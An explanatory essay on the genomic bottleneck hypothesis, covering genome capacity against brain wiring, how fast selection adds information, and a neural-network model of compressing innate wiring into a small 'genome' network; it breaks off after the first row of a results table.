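# The genomic bottleneck hypothesis: why innate values must be compact, and whether compact values generalise

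## What does the genomic bottleneck hypothesis claim?

The genomic bottleneck hypothesis is a neuroscientific account of how animals come to have abilities at birth. The human genome, a person's full set of DNA, holds less than a gigabyte of information, while a complete list of the connections in a human brain would take several hundred thousand times as much. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Anthony Zador (2019) called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and argued that animals therefore inherit short rules for wiring a brain. Zador also suggested that this limit may be useful, because short rules leave little room for detail that fits only the past. Other writers, several of whom work on AI safety, have since made related arguments about innate values, meaning what an animal is born to seek, avoid and care about.

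A foal can walk within hours of birth. Spiders hunt from the start, and squirrels jump from tree to tree within months. The foal has little time to learn to walk, since it spends much of those first hours lying down, and nobody shows it which muscle to contract when. Some learning may happen in the womb, but the most likely source of the ability is the foal's DNA. In an article from his institute, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Zador says of such animals that "their DNA encodes the instructions needed for them to execute these behaviors".

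A brain consists largely of neurons, cells that pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. What the brain does depends on its wiring, meaning which neurons connect and how strongly. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, so each letter can carry at most two bits.

An animal's innate prior is everything it is born with that biases how it behaves and what it learns. (In statistics, a prior is an expectation held before the data arrive.) The innate prior includes a foal's walking circuits and a rat's aversion to the smell of fox urine. The aversion is also part of the value prior, which is the part of the innate prior that determines what the animal seeks, avoids or finds rewarding.

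Two processes fit a brain to the world, one nested inside the other. The inner loop is learning, which changes synapses within one lifetime. The outer loop is evolution, which changes genomes over many generations. Zador likens evolution to a very slow trial-and-error algorithm whose only feedback is the number of offspring. The genome is almost the only channel between generations. The computer scientist Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that death wipes out what each generation has learned, though human culture is a partial exception. For example, a mare that has learned the safe way across a river can't pass that knowledge to her foal through her DNA.

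Abilities stored by the outer loop can give a species an advantage even if the inner loop could acquire them. Zador compares two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One is born at 98 per cent of its adult performance, while the other is born at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. All else being equal, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is more useful where conditions change too fast for genes to follow, or differ from place to place. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are.

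Overfitting means matching the accidents of past cases so closely that performance on new cases suffers. Zador illustrates it with a puzzle: what comes next after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10. A straight line through the four points gives the same answer, and a line has only two adjustable numbers. A polynomial of degree four has five, and with that much freedom a formula can pass through all four points and then go anywhere. Here is one that does:

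$$f(x) = 2x + \tfrac{4}{3}(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

The long product is zero when x is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the formula gives exactly 2, 4, 6 and 8. At x = 5 the product is 24, and four thirds of that is 32, which is added to 10 to give a prediction of 42. Replacing 4/3 with another number can change this prediction to any value, and the formula will still fit the first four points perfectly. The line can't be adjusted this way because two points determine it. The other two points then test the line, and it fits them both.

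A regulariser is any pressure towards simpler solutions that reduces overfitting, such as a ban on the higher powers of x. Using one means assuming that a simpler solution is more likely to be right. If the process behind the sequence was in fact about to produce 42, the line would be wrong and the ban would have done harm. Zador suggests that a small genome builds the same kind of assumption into an animal.

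### Four claims under one name

The phrase "genomic bottleneck" has had more than one meaning. Zador introduced it as the compression of innate processes into the genome, acting "as a regularizing constraint on the rules for wiring up a brain". Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper from Zador's own group, use it for the bare mismatch between the genome's capacity and the brain's complexity. The 2024 definition describes a fact about sizes. The 2019 definition already contains a theory of what that fact does for the animal. People who discuss the hypothesis often run four claims together:

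- The capacity claim: in an animal with a large brain, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections.
- The rules claim: the genome therefore carries rules, from which development builds the wiring.
- The generalisation claim: short rules serve an animal better in new situations than detailed ones would.
- The values claim: the same holds for innate values, so a compact value prior carries over to new conditions better than a detailed one.

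Zador argues outright for both the capacity claim and the rules claim. The capacity claim fails for some animals with small nervous systems, such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome with ample room for the whole wiring list. For mammals, hardly anyone disputes it. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller attacks several of the arguments about innate values discussed below, but he grants in the comments that the genome cannot specify every synapse, and adds that nobody says it does.

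The claim about rules is harder to assess because "rule" covers so much. One of Zador's examples is "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which completely specifies the wiring of a grid of any size. Another is an instruction to find, given the rules of Go, the network that plays Go as well as possible, which sets a goal and leaves the wiring to a search. Both are short, so a genome made of short rules might contain finished abilities, or mostly instructions for acquiring them. The word "rule" is also a metaphor. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, although many biologists have pictured it as one or the other. The instruction "connect to your neighbours" isn't written anywhere in DNA, and scientists use such rules to summarise the combined effect of a great many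 chemical interactions.

Zador is more careful about generalisation. He suggests that the limited genome may act as a regulariser, and that it may select for wiring rules that are more generic and so more likely to work on new problems. His main biological support is that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring even though they handle very different signals. This is decent evidence that mammals reuse one design for many tasks, but weaker evidence that limited genome space caused the reuse, since a design that works well might spread through the brain anyway. Shuvaev and colleagues later tested the idea on artificial neural networks and found that compression improved transfer to new tasks for complex problems but not for simple ones.

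Zador hardly discusses values in the 2019 paper. He mentions inborn attractions and aversions, such as a shark's attraction to blood, but only as evidence that much of behaviour is innate. He draws no conclusion about whether they are compact or how they fare in unfamiliar conditions. The claim about values draws on a separate line of argument, which AI safety researchers developed from 2022 onwards while trying to work out how a genome gives a person motives.

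Alex Turner, one of those researchers, argued that people learn the concept of death during their lives, and that the neurons that represent it probably differ from one person to the next. A gene therefore has no fixed target to connect to fear. In the comments on *The heritability of human values*, Turner claims only that the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires if and only if a person is thinking about death. It can specify circuits that respond to signals arriving at predictable places, such as those from the eye. Turner and Pope inferred that adult values grow, through learning, out of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry".

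Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, accepts most of this but rejects the word "crude". His *Two subsystems* (2022) divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out useless, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies drives and rewards from birth. He compares the steering subsystem to the part of a company's software that handles its particular business requirements, because it is full of species-specific provisions about vomiting, goosebumps, hunger and precipices. Replying to Miller, Byrnes guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. In his view, then, innate values are compact only relative to learned ones. Asterisk's *The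 Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also favours the view that evolution gave each animal many highly specific training signals suited to its niche.

Miller doubts that the address problem constrains evolution much. He argues that animals reliably evolve to track predators, mates, kin and offspring, so development must have ways of producing this behaviour, whether or not anyone can picture them. Turner replies that evolution does shape such behaviour, and that the open question is how.

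*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states most directly that human values are compact. It proposes that evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels, and that this is why an outside observer could hope to learn human values from a feasible amount of evidence. "Low-dimensional" means governed by few independent quantities, which is different from having a short description. A single measure of danger has one dimension, but a description of everything that should raise it might fill a book. One reader of the post doubted that the genome's limits help explain why values are compact, arguing that every effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simplicity. The reader also argued that what a person ends up valuing depends on a lifetime of complicated experience as well as on the reward circuitry.

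These arguments fall short of the values claim in the list in two ways. First, they have little to do with storage space. A few thousand lines of pseudocode take up some hundreds of kilobytes, and a genome can hold many times that. It is too small to list an animal's synapses but has room for a long, detailed set of drives, so if innate values are compact, the reason must be something other than storage, perhaps Turner's address problem. Second, Turner and Byrnes are explaining what genes can and cannot specify. An answer to the address problem would not settle whether a compact set of drives also guides an animal well in conditions its ancestors never met.

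### The mismatch argument before 2019

People debated inborn knowledge long before genetics existed, and Zador's title is a play on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. The mismatch became part of the debate in the second half of the twentieth century. Shuvaev and colleagues call it "long recognized" and cite Roger Sperry's 1963 paper on how growing nerve fibres use chemical markers to find their targets, and a 1996 review of the same problem by Marc Tessier-Lavigne and Corey Goodman.

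In 1973 the French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, with Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin, proposed a theory of development in which genes lay down a surplus of tentative connections and activity in the network then determines which of them survive. On this view the genes need to specify only an outline, so one would expect a small genome. Changeux presented the theory to general readers in his book *Neuronal Man* (1983).

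Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, drew a different lesson in the late 1980s. Miller recalls in the comments on *The heritability of human values* that they argued the genome can leave out anything the environment reliably supplies. Every child encounters solid objects and gravity, so an intuitive grasp of physics can develop without genes that specify how these behave. Miller adds that lungs need the right gases in the air to grow properly, but he thinks it would be odd to conclude that they learn their structure from the atmosphere.

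Two later books drew opposite conclusions from this mismatch. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and four colleagues argued against inborn knowledge. They held that knowledge is stored in the fine pattern of connection strengths in the cortex, and that there are far too many of these for genes to set. Genes can instead constrain the brain's overall architecture and the timing of its development. In *The Birth of the Mind* (2004), written after the Human Genome Project had found many fewer genes than biologists expected, Gary Marcus defended innate structure. He argued that genes act in combination and switch on under particular conditions, rather like the lines of a computer program, so a small number of them can build an elaborate structure before experience revises it. Zador cites Marcus's book when he suggests that inborn circuitry provides a scaffold for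 learning language.

People draw different conclusions from nearly the same figures. Jacob Cannell argued in a 2015 essay that the brain is a universal learning machine. Later, in the comments on *The heritability of human values*, he compared about 10^15 bits of synaptic capacity with about 10^9 bits of genome and called it "simply a physical fact that most cognitive complexity is learned, not innate". Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome holds it in compressed form. Byrnes, in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022), thinks that the amount of learning differs by region, and criticises Zador for lumping the whole brain together. He applies the mismatch only to certain parts, such as the cerebellum. The human cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, and he finds it hard to imagine that a genome of under a gigabyte specifies the exact inputs to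 each. If those inputs are random at the finest scale, the circuit that receives the granule cells' signals has to learn what they mean.

Another participant in the same discussion pointed out the flaw in inferring a mostly learned mind from a small genome. A program of a few gigabytes can generate far more than a few gigabytes of meaningful structure, but it cannot on its own generate structure whose description length (the number of bits in the shortest complete specification) exceeds the length of the program. Cannell's inference does hold for raw bits. If an adult brain contains 10^15 bits that no short rule could reproduce, nearly all of them must come from experience or chance. But the number of bits is a poor measure of ability, since the circuits that let a foal walk may have a very short description, far shorter than that of the memory of one particular field.

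## Is the genome too small to describe a brain, and why has it not grown?

The human genome has about 3 billion chemical letters, or bases. At two bits each they can hold 6 billion bits, which is 0.75 gigabytes. Zador rounds this up to 1 GB and compares it to an hour or so of streaming video. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, so at least 10^14 connections. One way to list them is to go through the neurons in turn and write down the address of every neuron that each one connects to. An address has to pick out one neuron among 10^11, which takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. The list is therefore longer than the genome by a factor of

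$$\frac{10^{14}\times 37}{3\times 10^{9}\times 2}=\frac{3.7\times 10^{15}}{6\times 10^{9}}\approx 600{,}000$$

This is a little under six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Zador writes "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than his own figures give. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, with 10^10 neurons and at least 10^15 bits of wiring, and get five to six orders of magnitude. The difference doesn't matter much, because the counts of neurons and synapses are rough.

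A more efficient encoding would shorten the list, but it would still be far too long for the genome. The order in which a neuron's thousand targets are listed carries no information, and ignoring it saves about 9 bits per connection. Many connections are short, so an address could often identify a neuron within a small neighbourhood, with fewer bits. But even at one bit per synapse, the list would take 10^14 bits, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. The list also omits the strength of each connection. Zador thinks a few more bits per synapse would cover this, since synapses are noisy and their strengths may not be very precise.

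A small animal's genome can be large enough to list every connection between its neurons. For the worm *C. elegans*, a table of connections with a row and a column for each of its 302 neurons has about 90,000 entries. At one bit per entry, the worm's genome has room for some two thousand such tables. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A table in the genome would explain this uniformity, but rules for wiring the neurons could also produce it.

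The fruit fly's genome is close to the size needed to list the connections in its brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron's address takes about 17 bits, so a list of every synapse would take about 850 million bits, against roughly 360 million for the genome. But connected neurons often share many synapses. A list of only the pairs with at least five synapses between them would have fewer than 3 million entries and take about 50 million bits, which would easily fit in the genome.

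| Animal | Genome capacity (bits) | Wiring list or table (bits) | Wiring ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^4 | 0.0005 |
| Fruit fly | 3.6 × 10^8 | 8.5 × 10^8 | 2.4 |
| Human | 6 × 10^9 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 600,000 |

### Short descriptions of large circuits

These figures are for a wiring diagram with no pattern. A regular circuit can have a much shorter description. Kolmogorov complexity defines description length precisely, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given object and then stops. A billion alternating 0s and 1s have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints them. So do the first billion binary digits of pi, although they look random. A billion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a billion bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself will reproduce it.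 *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) contrasts this with Claude Shannon's more widely used measure, which depends on how probable each possible message is. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on probabilities and applies to one particular object, such as one brain.

There are at most 2^(6 × 10^9) genomes of 6 × 10^9 bits, so on their own they can determine at most that many wiring diagrams. The number of possible diagrams is on the order of 2^(3.7 × 10^15), so almost none of them has a matching genome. But an animal only needs a diagram that works, and the working ones may be much more regular than the rest. Nobody can settle this by calculating the complexity of a real brain, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A compression program can show that a diagram is simple, but it can also fail to compress a simple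 diagram, just as it can fail to compress the digits of pi even though a short program generates them.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. For computers this matters little, since a translator of fixed length can convert one language into another. For a genome, the language is the living cell plus the laws of physics, and much of development follows from these without being encoded. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that the genome doesn't encode how membranes stretch or how cells stick together, and only has to steer such processes. A fertilised egg also contains proteins, and chemical packaging around its DNA that makes some genes accessible and others not. These are inherited outside the DNA sequence, although the parents' genomes directed their production. They could hardly close the gap, since one extra bit of packaging for every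 base would add 3 billion bits and reduce the mismatch from a factor of about 600,000 to about 400,000.

Chance supplies far more bits. Genetically identical animals turn out differently even when experimenters make their conditions as similar as they can. If a neuron needs a thousand inputs of a certain type, and it doesn't matter which cells provide them, the genome doesn't have to specify the cells, and development can leave the choice to chance. A large share of the 3.7 × 10^15 bits may record choices like these. Those bits describe one particular brain, but the animal would do just as well with different ones. Learning adds more bits during life, which the genome doesn't have to specify either.

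### How much of the genome carries information?

The figure of 6 billion bits for the genome is also an upper limit. Barely 2 per cent of human DNA consists of protein-coding genes, according to Quanta Magazine, and some unknown part of the rest controls when and where those genes are active. To estimate how much of the DNA matters, biologists compare species and look for stretches that have changed less than they would have through random mutation alone. Such stretches are under purifying selection, meaning that individuals with a new change there tend to leave fewer offspring. Rands and colleagues put the share at 8.2 per cent in 2014, and the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammal species, put it at about 10.7 per cent in 2023. Peck and Waxman use "at least 7%", or 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. If a tenth of the genome matters, the mismatch with the brain's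 wiring list rises to a factor of about 6 million, and that tenth also has to contain the instructions for building the liver and the immune system.

Counting letters like this can overstate the information in a genome. Peck and Waxman illustrate this with a standard simulation, the NK model, in which a population starts from a random genome and improves by changing one letter at a time until every further change would do harm. If each letter affects fitness independently, about three quarters of the letters change, and the final sequence reflects a great deal of selection. If the effect of each letter depends on all the others, a genome of 5 million letters stops improving after about 17 changes. Every letter is then under purifying selection, so the usual count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly the whole sequence is left over from the random start. Real genomes presumably lie between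 these extremes.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He imagined software that accumulates mostly at random, while a programmer can fix only a limited number of bits. Nearly every bit in the finished code might do something, even though the programmer chose very few of them.

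Counting the letters under detectable selection can also miss information. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) argue that selection too weak to detect at any single letter may shift thousands of them slightly, and that these shifts could together determine a trait quite precisely. They also think that the stretches under detectable selection hold less than two bits per letter, because many alternative sequences would work equally well. So 50 to 80 megabytes is a reasonable figure for the amount of DNA under detectable selection, but it doesn't measure how much information evolution has stored there.

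### Blueprint, program or generative model

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues in his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that the genome contains information for growing a brain but no description of the finished one. He illustrates this with Rule 110, a pattern generator that starts with a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. The pattern is intricate, and there is no known general way to find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. Hiesinger thinks brains develop in the same way, which he describes as information unfolding over time. Genes that become active late act on whatever cells and contacts exist by then, and these depend on everything that happened earlier.

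Growing a brain from a genome, like running a program, doesn't add to the description length. Growth adds time and energy, which turn a short description into a working structure. Hiesinger's account helps explain how a genome containing so little information could produce a brain. It also suggests that the only way to find out what a mutation will do to a brain is often to grow the animal.

Mitchell and Cheney find fault with each of the comparisons that biologists have used for the genome. The parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the building, but most DNA doesn't correspond to particular parts of the body. A blueprint also doesn't include instructions for building. "Program" suggests explicit instructions that run in a fixed order and always give the same result, but development doesn't seem to work that way. A recipe is a better comparison, because a baker can leave much of the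 work to chemistry, but scientists can't use it to calculate anything. Some theorists call the genome a resource that the developing organism draws on, which Mitchell and Cheney consider too vague.

Their own proposal comes from machine learning. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, such as pictures of horses, after passing it through a middle layer too small to store the pictures. The network therefore has to find a smaller set of quantities, known as latent variables, from which its second half can approximately rebuild them. After training, this second half can also generate pictures of new horses, which makes it a generative model. In the comparison, evolution compresses the information, DNA holds the latent variables and the growing embryo rebuilds from them. A change in a DNA letter may slightly alter how strongly one molecule sticks to another, and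 many such affinities together make some courses of development more likely than others. This fits the finding that most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, and that most variants affect several traits.

The comparison between the genome and an autoencoder has gaps, some of which Mitchell and Cheney point out. An embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, and rebuild it each time a new type of cell appears. An autoencoder also learns from the difference between each picture and its reconstruction, while selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves. Mitchell and Cheney ask how such coarse feedback adjusts the right DNA letters, and leave the question open.

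The 2026 Quanta Magazine article questions whether any human technology is a good comparison for the genome. Human DNA contains hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of enhancers, which are stretches that help switch genes on. Some are millions of letters away from the gene they influence. Most enhancers respond only to a particular mixture of proteins, and the same protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. The mixture changes with signals from neighbouring cells and from outside the body. The article therefore uses a description by the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller instead, who compared the genome to "an exquisitely sensitive reactive system".

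This is a good reason to distrust the word "algorithm", but it doesn't change how much information the genome can hold. A cell can read the same sequence in a hundred contexts and get a hundred results without the sequence getting any longer. Signals from outside do add information, but most of it comes from the animal's surroundings, not its ancestors. Context dependence is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to write down the innate prior as a short text, because much of what a stretch of DNA does depends on the cell it is in.

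### Why a bigger genome would not help

Zador observes that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal, and that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. He infers that the human genome could have been much larger, and that its limited capacity might therefore be "a feature rather than a bug".

The lungfish is weak evidence for that. A genome 40 times the size of ours could hold 2.4 × 10^11 bits, about 1/15,000 of what it would take to list the connections of a human brain. Holding the full list would take almost 2 × 10^15 letters, and a single copy of that genome would be about 600 kilometres long, compared with one metre for ours. Every cell would have to carry it and copy it before dividing. A full list was therefore never a realistic alternative, whether or not short rules work better in new situations.

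Most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeats, largely the remains of transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Humans also have a great deal of this DNA. If only a tenth of the human genome is under detectable selection, useful instructions could probably occupy most of the rest, so a lack of space is unlikely to be keeping the innate prior short. Genomes do grow, but useful information accumulates much more slowly, and population geneticists have been trying to estimate the rate since Motoo Kimura's 1961 paper on the subject.

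### How fast selection adds information

Kimura concluded that a species gains at most about one bit of information per generation. If a population doubles every generation and half of the young then die, determining which half survives is like answering one yes-or-no question. Robert Worden extended the limit to sexual species in 1995. His postscript to that paper, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), gives the limit as log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per pair. Four offspring give a limit of one bit, and sixteen give three. Worden counts only information that shows up in the body or in behaviour. For example, a species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed individuals gains one bit by becoming entirely blue-eyed.

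Real rates would be well below the limit. Worden works through the case of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owners 20 per cent more offspring. The chance of all 40 bits arising together is about one in 10^12, so he supposes that the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each worth 2 per cent. At the start of a stage, one individual in 2^4, or 16, has the right four bits by luck. Their share grows by a factor of 1.02 per generation and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the species gains

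$$\frac{40\ \text{bits}}{1{,}300\ \text{generations}}\approx 0.03\ \text{bits per generation}$$

even without the time it takes for useful variants to appear. Worden then applies the limit to brains. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations, and if a tenth of a bit per generation went into brain design, the total is 10 million bits. That is 1.25 megabytes, roughly a sixtieth of the part of the human genome under detectable selection. The tenth is his guess, made for illustration, so the total is only as good as that.

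The physicist David MacKay disputed the limit in 1999 and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If the bits start out random, an individual's fitness typically differs from the average by about √G/2. Removing the less fit half of the population raises the average by much of that amount. Without sex, the survivors soon become near-copies of a few winners, and further progress depends on new mutations. With sex, each child gets a new mixture of its parents' bits, which restores the variation, so the next round of selection raises the average by about as much again. The gain is on the order of √G bits per generation, or 10,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits.

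Worden replies that fitness is nothing like a sum. Whether a protein folds properly depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, so fitness is more like a product. The protein example is a serious problem for a model in which every DNA letter contributes separately to fitness. The broader argument that fitness is like a product is less convincing, because multiplying many factors close to 1 has much the same effect as adding small amounts. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each good variant multiplies fitness by a fixed factor, and populations that mix their genes still hold more information for a given amount of selection than populations that don't.

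The same paper proves a more general limit. To measure information, Hledík and colleagues compare the outcomes that evolution produces under selection with those it would produce by chance alone. If selection reliably fixes n letters that would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits. The most a population can gain in one generation, in the notation of the paper, is

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,\langle C\rangle$$

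where N is the size of the population and C measures, in bits, how much its members differ in fitness. The factor k is 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents, and 1 in asexual species. Each new generation involves kN selections of a parent, and differences in fitness can bias each of these by C bits on average, which is how population size enters. Kimura and Worden treated evolution as if chance played no part, and their limit is smaller by a factor of about N.

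A population comes near the higher limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection mostly makes a variant spread faster. In the extreme case, where only carriers of one variant reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation and the population gains one bit per unit of C.

With a population of 10,000, k = 2 and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that is 6 × 10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of the capacity of the human genome. At one bit per generation, the total would be 125 kilobytes. Hledík and colleagues doubt that the rate ever came close to 600 bits per generation, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between 1 and 600 bits per generation.

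Selection also has to maintain the information already in the genome, since copying errors damage some of it in every generation. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, tried to calculate how much meaningful DNA a genome can maintain under this constraint. In a stable population, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise, and he reasoned that removing each one takes on average one death, however slight its effect. With about one error per 10^8 letters copied, and one bit of selection per generation, he estimated that a mammal could maintain roughly 10^8 meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. He then simulated a sexual population, and the result didn't match his estimate. Wei Dai's version of the program suggested that the number of letters selection can maintain scales with the inverse square of the error rate, which might allow the entire genome to be meaningful.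 Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation, although he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

Hledík and colleagues give formulas that help explain the failure. When selection on each gene is strong, a population can maintain about 0.7/μ bits per unit of C, where μ is the error rate per letter. When selection is weak and sex keeps reshuffling the genes, the figure rises to about N/μ, where N is the population size. For an error rate of 10^-8 and a population of 10,000, these come to 7 × 10^7 and 10^12 bits. In one simulation of 1,000 genes, selection shifted each gene only slightly, which added less than a tenth of a bit per gene, but the total maintained was 88 bits at a C of just 0.0012. Links between genes would lower these figures, and nobody has yet proved a general limit on how much information a population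 can maintain. Still, copying errors alone no longer seem a good explanation for why mammals don't have much more working DNA.

### Is small capacity a feature?

If Kimura and Worden are roughly right, the innate prior is short because selection supplies few bits, and it would be short whether or not this helped animals in new situations. Worden's 10 million bits for brain design would take up less than a five-hundredth of the genome. Animals might still benefit as a side effect, because fitting an accident of the past takes information, much as the polynomial that predicted 42 needed more adjustable numbers than the line. A species that gains a tenth of a bit per generation for its brain cannot store many accidents. In that case the slowness of selection would be the regulariser, and genome size would matter little. Mitchell and Cheney also look beyond genome size, attributing compression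 to the burdens imposed by adapting and by connections between genes, though they list the pressures behind it among their open questions.

If real populations come closer to the limit that Hledík and colleagues proved, the supply of information constrains them much less, and storage could matter after all. Hledík and colleagues note that genome size may limit most species more than copying errors do. But a population that gains hundreds of bits per generation also has room for plenty of detail that fits only past conditions, such as a preference suited to one unusually dry millennium.

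Neither version gives much support to Zador's inference from the lungfish. Testing whether limited capacity helps would require comparing how well related species cope with unfamiliar conditions when their genomes hold different amounts of functional information. Total genome size is easy to measure, but it can't stand in for functional information because so much of the difference between species is repetitive DNA.

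## How can a few rules build a circuit that works at birth?

The innate prior still has to produce working circuits, whatever keeps it short. Zador's rule that each neuron connects to its nearest neighbours gives a plain grid, and a rule that it connects only to neighbours of the opposite colour gives a more intricate pattern. In an embryo, molecules on the surface of each cell can take the place of colours. Growing nerve fibres recognise these molecules, so development can follow a rule such as "fibres with molecule A attach to cells with molecule B". Neural activity can also help form circuits. In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg simulated a patch of visual cortex in which connections changed with use, and its neurons organised themselves into groups that each responded to edges at a particular angle.

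Rules like these treat neurons alike if they have the same surroundings or the same molecules, so they build the same small circuit repeatedly. This suits the visual cortex, because every part of an image needs much the same processing, but not web-building, which depends on connecting particular sensations to particular movements in the right order. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that repeated modules can't directly encode such specialised knowledge or a rat's fear of fox odour, so they looked for a richer kind of rule that would still fit into a small genome.

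### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Their model uses artificial neural networks, in which neurons pass numbers to one another and each connection multiplies the number it carries by an adjustable weight. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Shuvaev and colleagues call the network that performs the task the p-network, for "phenotype". A much smaller g-network represents the genome. Given the labels of two neurons in the p-network, it outputs the weight of the connection between them.

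Their simplest p-network reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. It has 784 input neurons (one per pixel), a middle layer of 800 neurons, and ten output neurons (one per digit), with 636,010 parameters, or adjustable numbers, in total. Each neuron's label is ten binary digits, each showing whether one kind of surface molecule is present. An input neuron's label gives its pixel's column in five binary digits and its row in the other five. The middle neurons are labelled 1 to 800 in binary.

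The pixel labels use a Gray code, which writes numbers so that each differs from the next in only one digit. In ordinary binary, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so the labels of two adjacent pixels could differ in every digit. In Gray code, the same numbers are 01000 and 11000. Shuvaev and colleagues explain in a 2021 preprint of the paper that this makes it easier to discover wiring rules that depend on position.

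The procedure alternates between training and compression:

1. Give the p-network random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the g-networks, one for each layer of connections, to predict the p-network's new weights from the labels.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with these predictions, which are only approximate because the g-networks are too small to memorise every weight.
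4. Train the p-network again from there, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

At the end, the g-networks generate a p-network, and the researchers test it on new images without training it any further. Its score is the innate performance. The overall aim is to minimise

$$J = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

where G is the genome, E₀ is the p-network's error before any learning, and H is the amount of information in the genome. The number λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting to make the genome one bit shorter. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues use the number of g-network parameters as a stand-in for H. They choose a size in advance, which fixes the second term, and then try to reduce the first.

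Step 2 trains the g-networks only to match weights, not to read digits, so a single round of compression could easily lose the details that matter most. Repetition probably helps because many sets of weights let the p-network read digits well, and some have much shorter descriptions than others. Each cycle restarts training from weights that the g-networks can generate, which should draw the p-network towards solutions that are easy to compress.

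### Why the g-network can stay small

A p-network with N neurons has up to N² connections, but log₂ N binary digits are enough to give every neuron its own label. The g-network takes two labels at a time, so it needs 2 log₂ N inputs. Suppose it has two middle layers of 30 and 10 neurons, as in one of the versions used for digits. Its number of parameters is then

$$P(N) = 60\log_2 N + 351$$

Doubling the number of neurons in the p-network quadruples the possible connections but adds only 60 parameters to the g-network. With 1,024 neurons, there are about a million possible connections, and the g-network has 951 parameters. With 1,048,576 neurons, there are about a trillion possible connections, and the g-network has 1,551 parameters. For a p-network with 10^11 neurons, as many as a human brain has, the g-network would need only about 2,600 parameters.

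Other ways of compressing a network don't scale like this. Removing unnecessary connections shortens the list of connections, but Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the list for the sparsely connected human cortex would still take about 260 terabytes. Some earlier methods keep a short string of numbers for every neuron, so their storage grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The g-network method generates its neuron labels by simple counting, so it doesn't have to store them.

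The formula gives the smallest g-network that can distinguish N neurons, but it doesn't show whether the resulting circuit is useful. Like a genome, a g-network this small can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible wiring diagrams, and only experiments can show whether that fraction includes good ones. The model also starts with every neuron labelled, while a cell in an embryo has to acquire its surface molecules through development.

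### How well the networks do at birth

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the method on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on either. Compression here means the number of parameters in the p-network divided by the number in its g-networks.

| Task | Compression | Innate performance | Fully trained |
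|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
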